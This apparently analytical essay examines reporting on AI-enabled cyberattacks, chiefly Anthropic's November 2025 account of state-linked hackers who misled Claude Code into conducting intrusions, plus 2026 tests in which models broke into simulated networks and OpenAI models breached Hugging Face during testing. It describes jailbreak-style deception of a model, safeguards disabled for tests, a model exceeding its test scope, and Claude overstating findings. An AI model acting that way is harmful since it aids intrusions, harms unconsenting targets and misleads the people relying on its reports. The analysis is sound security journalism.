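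Sabin gave the argument its own section in October. Wendi Whitmore, the chief security intelligence officer at Palo Alto Networks, said that automation had helped a large transport manufacturer cut its response time to attacks from three weeks to 19 minutes. The figure covers one customer, chosen by the seller, and the story doesn't define response time. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, expected AI to find flaws that no human could and to respond to intruders in milliseconds. She thought this could give defenders the advantage "if we get that right".

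In October, Sabin identified Easterly only by her old government job. Axios had reported exclusively in August that Easterly was joining the advisory board of Huntress, a security company developing AI tools for defence, and readers should have had that information too.

Microsoft's Project Ire is a more useful test of the argument because it has published error rates. The prototype agent examines software and decides whether it is malicious, which can take a skilled analyst hours. Microsoft tried it on nearly 4,000 files that its antivirus product, Defender, had flagged. Nearly nine in ten of the files Ire labeled malicious actually were, but it caught only about a quarter of all the malicious files.

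If 1,000 of the 4,000 files were malicious, Ire would catch 250 and miss 750. About 90% of the files it flags are malicious, so it would flag about 278 in total, 28 of them wrongly. An analyst could use Ire to decide which files to examine first, but relying on it alone would let three in four malicious files through. Microsoft called the overall performance "moderate".

Errors like these probably hurt a defender more than an attacker. Artemis lost some time when it followed a false lead, but a single missed file can let an intruder in. Whitmore responds that defenders have many layers. Three independent layers that each missed 75% of malicious files would together miss about 42% (0.75³). In practice the combined figure would usually be higher, because different layers tend to miss some of the same files.

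Whitmore's own chief executive, Nikesh Arora, was less optimistic. On 5 December, Sabin reported in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) that Arora expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. He attributed this mostly to the time customers need to buy the tools, give the supplier access and connect everything, rather than to the quality of the tools. Criminals have no such process. Arora's staff weren't using AI coding agents because they didn't know which models were behind them, and the company's source code protects 82,000 customers. This caution is sensible, but it also illustrates why defenders are slower.

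Sabin pointed out that Arora's warning was "partly a sales pitch". The same applies to Whitmore's optimism, since a customer who believes either of them has a reason to buy from Palo Alto Networks. Microsoft sells Defender, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they recommend for defence. A speaker's commercial interest therefore does little to show which side is right. Checkable figures deserve more weight, and in 2025 they favoured Arora's argument.

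### The forecasts against 2026

The longest period Venables gave ended in October 2026. By then AI agents had carried out a largely automated attack on a real company, but the attackers weren't the state-backed hackers Venables had in mind.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. OpenAI didn't intend the attack, but its researchers had turned off the models' safeguards for the test. Axios cited Bloomberg's sources, who said the models did work in hours that would have taken a human hacker weeks. Reuters' sources described a days-long hacking spree that OpenAI didn't notice until after the FBI had heard about it. The case goes beyond Artemis because nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to a test.

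Criminals were also getting closer to largely automated attacks. Earlier that month Axios covered JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which one hacker used AI agents to write the exploit code, steal the data and negotiate with the victim, according to the security company Sysdig. At one point the agent rewrote its exploit in 31 seconds. But Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, doubted some details. The bitcoin address for the ransom may have been a hallucination, which would have prevented the hacker from collecting payment, and the attack hadn't encrypted the data in a way that would let the victim recover it.

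Anthropic reported the Claude Code espionage campaign less than three weeks after Sabin published Venables's forecast. The campaign more closely matches the part of the forecast about states, but people dispute how automated it was.

Test results also changed quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had. In an earlier study by their organisation, the think tank RAND, people struggled even with AI's help, and the benefit wasn't statistically significant. The newer finding is evidence against the claim that AI only speeds up experienced hackers.

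Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests whether models can complete the many steps of an attack, which tests of single skills don't measure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on it of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate set of tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 30% of the "Medium" challenges, 39% of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. The labels are at best a rough guide to difficulty, since the model did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones.

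The clearest result came on 1 December 2026, in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy is a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it.

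GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs without human help, with a median time of about 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 runs that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every run. Luck is unlikely to explain much of GPT-6.2 Astra's result, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed on all 12 runs only about 5% of the time. Both successful models also built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen before in its test networks. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

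Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes test conditions that favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. As with Artemis a year earlier, nobody was trying to remove the intruder. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a company.

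In December 2025, Axios had listed three things that an attack still needed: a human operator, specialised tooling and a jailbreak. The first two were no longer needed on Zero Energy, and the jailbreak was unnecessary only because the institute had disabled the safeguards. Hackers may soon not need a jailbreak either. After the Hugging Face breach, experts told Axios that openly downloadable models would be able to do the same within months, and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called removing their safeguards "trivial".

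## Anthropic's November 2025 report on Chinese hackers and the dispute over it

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, with people doing only a small part of the work. Within days, security researchers argued over how much Claude had done and whether anyone outside Anthropic could check.

### What Anthropic reported

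Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company discovered the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts and notified the affected organisations and the authorities. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" but named no victims. Diaz Munoz (2025), in *AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, puts the number of intrusions at four.

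The hackers chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then surveyed each target's systems, found and tested weaknesses, collected passwords and moved through the network. It sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service and documented everything. The hackers seem to have passed their access on to other teams afterwards.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work". People approved the main steps, such as breaking in, using stolen passwords and taking data. In a shorter blog post with the same title, Anthropic wrote that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, which apparently means per target.

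Claude also made things up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic wrote in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings", but in the blog post, which probably had many more readers, it wrote that this happened only "occasionally". Anthropic also wrote in the original post that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. It corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", so the original rate was probably hundreds of times too high.

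### "Fully automated", then "out of reach"

On 16 November, Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* reported that Anthropic had uncovered what it "says is the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack". Anthropic had claimed that a large-scale attack was carried out "without substantial human intervention", not that it was fully automated, and had named Claude's invented findings as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that "it's not fully automatic or fully agentic".

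Axios also asked readers to imagine Chinese spies tampering with a US water system "with just a few clicks". Klein described an operator who entered a target and clicked a button, but people had first built the software behind it. The campaign was also espionage, not sabotage. Axios correctly reported "several" breaches, whereas CyberScoop, otherwise more careful, wrote that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

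Two days later, Axios' *Fortune 500 scrambles after Anthropic's warning of automated cyberattacks* described the hackers as automating only "parts of" their campaigns. Neither story mentioned the invented findings. On 16 December, Axios called fully autonomous attacks "out of reach" and cited this campaign as an example, because the hackers had needed to trick Claude. Its 23 December summary counted the campaign among the cases that still needed a human operator.

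Axios's November and December wordings seem to contradict each other because its definition of a "fully" autonomous attack became stricter, while the facts about the campaign stayed the same. In November, Axios defined such an attack as one in which agents carry out an entire operation "with minimal human input", which arguably includes a campaign with a few approvals per target. In December, even needing a jailbreak was enough to disqualify an attack.

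That explains the change but doesn't excuse the November sentence, which attributed to Anthropic a claim Anthropic had ruled out. The December wording was better, but Axios didn't tell readers that it was using a different standard. The web version of the December story, Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025), ended by sending readers to the November one to "go deeper". In February 2026 Axios devoted a whole issue to what the first major AI-enabled cyberattacks "will" look like, three months after announcing that the age of such attacks had arrived.

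Anthropic's description of the earlier extortion campaign also shifted. In August, Klein said that Claude was executing it "end-to-end", but in November Anthropic wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop". Anthropic seems to have used "autonomous" to mean something like more autonomous than the last case.

### What the 80–90% measures

Anthropic measured the division of work against three different totals. According to the full report, Claude did 80 to 90% of "tactical work", while people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". According to the blog post, Claude did 80 to 90% "of the campaign". Tactical work doesn't include choosing the targets or building the software that directed Claude. Klein called building that software the hardest part of the entire system and "human intensive". Counting both tasks would lower Claude's share, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

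Anthropic's method is also a problem. The company derived the estimate from the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns, and argued that the tempo "proves" the hackers used an autonomous model. But speed only proves that a machine was acting, not that it was making decisions, since an ordinary network scanner can also send thousands of requests after one click.

The full report gives two more informative examples. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the second, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The person's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%, so the figure of 80 to 90% for Claude's share looks, if anything, a little low for these stages. Still, the ten minutes a person spends deciding whether to break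 into a government agency may matter more than the hours of scanning before it.

The best argument for the figure is Klein's estimate that the same work would have taken about ten people. If one operator replaced ten, the hackers saved 90% of the labour. But this is also an estimate, and it doesn't separate what Claude contributed from what the other software did. Jen Easterly, the former head of CISA, raised this point on LinkedIn while crediting Anthropic for disclosing the attack. CyberScoop quotes her complaint that outsiders don't know "which tasks were truly accelerated by AI", which ones standard tools could have done, or how often people had to step in.

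Anthropic could answer most of this by publishing a redacted log of one intrusion that shows who started each step and how often a person corrected Claude. Running the same tools with an ordinary script would show how much Claude added.

### Whether outsiders can check it

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and concluded that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". An offensive security specialist who goes by djnn made the same argument at greater length. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes djnn's list of omissions, which included the tools the hackers used, the kind of information they took and any way for a security team to recognise an AI agent on its network.

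Axios covered this complaint on 18 November and noted that Anthropic had also left out the prompts. It included a reply from Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal, which vets companies' suppliers. Hamal said many threat-intelligence reports leave out such details because security firms have become more afraid of lawsuits over sharing sensitive information. He also said executives on his company's security council shared the critics' frustration.

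Hamal's reply reasonably defends Anthropic's conduct, but it doesn't make the company's claims easier to check. Other companies had published more. In October, for example, the security firm Volexity released a report, with indicators, on a suspected Chinese group that it believed was using LLMs. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from signs such as the group's nonsensical decisions, whereas Anthropic could see what the hackers typed. A convincing public case would need both kinds of evidence.

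Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others, but didn't want to release them publicly. Some outsiders could therefore have checked parts of Anthropic's report. Withholding the prompts makes sense because they could help others repeat the attack. It's harder to see why Anthropic withheld every network address, since the hackers already knew they had lost their accounts.

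Mitre's public catalogue of attacks now has an entry for the campaign. The entry follows Anthropic's account step by step and identifies no further victims or technical traces, so it does not independently confirm that account. The public evidence still seems to come from Anthropic alone.

Anthropic's later practice supports the critics, because it shows that an AI lab can publish technical details of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that it includes indicators of compromise and that security experts largely applauded it. An Associated Press story on the website of the US radio station WDBO also mentions snippets of malicious code and prompts. The new report doesn't verify the 2025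 campaign, though, and Martin notes that it gives no broader figures on how much misuse Anthropic detects.

### Whether the attack was new

The sceptics could draw much of their case from Anthropic's own report. The hackers relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools for security testing, and most of the roughly 30 targets apparently kept them out. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quotes Beaumont as writing, "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here." According to the same article, researchers had found that AI agents didn't automate attacks much better than decades-old tools, which defenders know how to detect.

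Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica in a remark that Axios repeated that he refused to believe attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". The Artemis study weakened this objection a month later by showing that Claude Code refused a hacking task that the same model carried out inside different software. Hackers who had spent months on their own software could plausibly have got results that a researcher with an ordinary account couldn't.

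Anthropic agreed that the tools were common but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that if hackers can get this far by combining tools that anyone can download, other groups can copy them. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, also saw a benefit in speed and scale, at least for hackers who care more about breaking into as many targets as possible than staying hidden.

The low success rate, four breaches in 30 attempts (13%), is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody has published the rate for human teams against the same targets. If ten people would have breached eight of them, one operator with Claude would still have achieved five times as many breaches per person. The invented findings are a more serious limit because someone has to check them. Albert Ziegler, the head of AI at Xbow, compared a model looking for flaws to an eager dog that fetches something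 and insists it's the ball. In CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, Ziegler accepts that LLMs speed up parts of an attack but says their autonomy varies greatly with the task.

The individual techniques were therefore old, so the claim to novelty depends on how much of the campaign Claude directed, and thus on Anthropic's estimate of 80–90%.

### Whether China was behind it

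Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence" but didn't publish its reasons. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story, points out this omission. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. He said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-backed groups, and the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein added that there was more evidence he couldn't disclose.

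The working hours are weak evidence because they fit anyone in that time zone and are easy to fake. The overlap in infrastructure is probably the strongest of these points, and it's also the one others could have tested if indicators had been published.

Some critics thought it made no sense for Chinese spies to use Claude. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why they would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected them to build their own tool, which no American company could monitor. Saade concluded that "they did want to be seen" and suggested that the campaign might have been a message to Washington.

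A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the job and the hackers accepted the risk. Other state-backed groups have done the same. Microsoft and OpenAI reported two Chinese groups using OpenAI's models in February 2024, and in 2026 Martin described hackers linked to Russian foreign intelligence using Claude against more than 20 organisations.

Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said he wasn't familiar with the report, criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking. The Star called the report's claim "refuted" in its headline, but Lin offered no evidence against it. A finding from a government or security firm that had examined the victims' systems would be much stronger evidence than either side's statement.

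### Marketing or a case for regulation

Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Jones (2025) argued more mildly in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing* that the disclosure advertised the strength of Anthropic's model and cast the company as the industry's "playground safety captain". But Jones also credited Anthropic with publishing things that other companies often try to hide.

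Senator Chris Murphy responded to the news by calling for AI regulation to become a national priority "tomorrow". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain, were manipulating him. He believed Anthropic was scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Axios quoted Murphy near the top of its 16 November story but didn't include LeCun's reply. Meta also had a stake in the question, since it had built much of its AI strategy on models that anyone could download.

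Anthropic's report supports the marketing charge better than the political one. Anthropic argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it "crucial for cyber defense", and mentioned that its own investigators had used Claude extensively. Whether or not the argument is true, it helps sell Claude. Anthropic recommended better safeguards, more sharing of threat information, and more use of AI by defenders, but it didn't ask for any law or for limits on open models.

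Neither charge disproves Anthropic's account of the campaign, and treating every disclosure as an advertisement has a downside. CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) argues that Anthropic caught the attack only because it happened on Anthropic's own platform. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned in 2026 that companies will stop sharing such findings if nobody rewards or requires it.

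### Questions to suppliers and a hearing in Congress

Axios covered the report's effect on business on 18 November, in a story that ran second in that day's newsletter, behind a Microsoft product for tracking AI agents. It opened with the claim that Fortune 500 leaders were "panicked". The evidence came from Hamal, who said executives had been flooding SecurityPal with questions about whether their tools were safe and whether they relied on similar coding agents. Hamal's company makes its money from such questions, and Axios named no worried executive and gave no numbers. The story supports a rise in enquiries at one company, but doesn't show that Fortune 500 leaders were panicked. Hamal's own advice was calm. He recommended taking care of the basics and keeping new AI agents on company servers instead of exposing them to the open internet.

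Axios also said Anthropic's report prompted a hearing on 17 December before two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee. Anthropic's Logan Graham told members that companies needed "good and quick and sensitive channels" for warning the government about new AI threats, and ways to warn each other. CyberScoop reported that Graham also wanted faster security testing of models by AI companies and government bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a ban on selling high-performance chips to China.

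The chip request doesn't follow directly from the campaign, because the hackers used an American model through its developer's own service. Graham linked the two by arguing that attackers would "find other ways to access this technology" even if American companies improved their safeguards. That is plausible, but it concerns future attacks rather than this one.

Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google, called for more industry-wide security standards for building and deploying AI. Hansen also urged defenders to use AI, since the tools that find flaws for attackers can also help fix them.

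Axios's account of the hearing focused on how unsure Congress was. Josh Brecheen, the Republican who chaired the oversight subcommittee, called the hearing "an exploratory exercise" for members who weren't experts. Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the cyber subcommittee, told the witnesses, "You've got our attention," and suggested the subcommittee could form a working group with industry.

Axios left out the harder questions for Anthropic, which CyberScoop reported. Some members asked why the company had taken two weeks to identify the attackers. Graham answered that the attackers had made a well-resourced and sophisticated effort to get around the safeguards. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, couldn't believe how easily they had succeeded, and thought a request for help finding vulnerabilities should raise "an instant flag". He was asking for someone to review suspicious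 requests in real time, not for Claude to refuse them all. Most of the flagged requests would come from defenders, since security staff ask for the same help every day for legitimate reasons. But Graham's answer about the attackers' resources didn't explain why Anthropic couldn't review requests this way.
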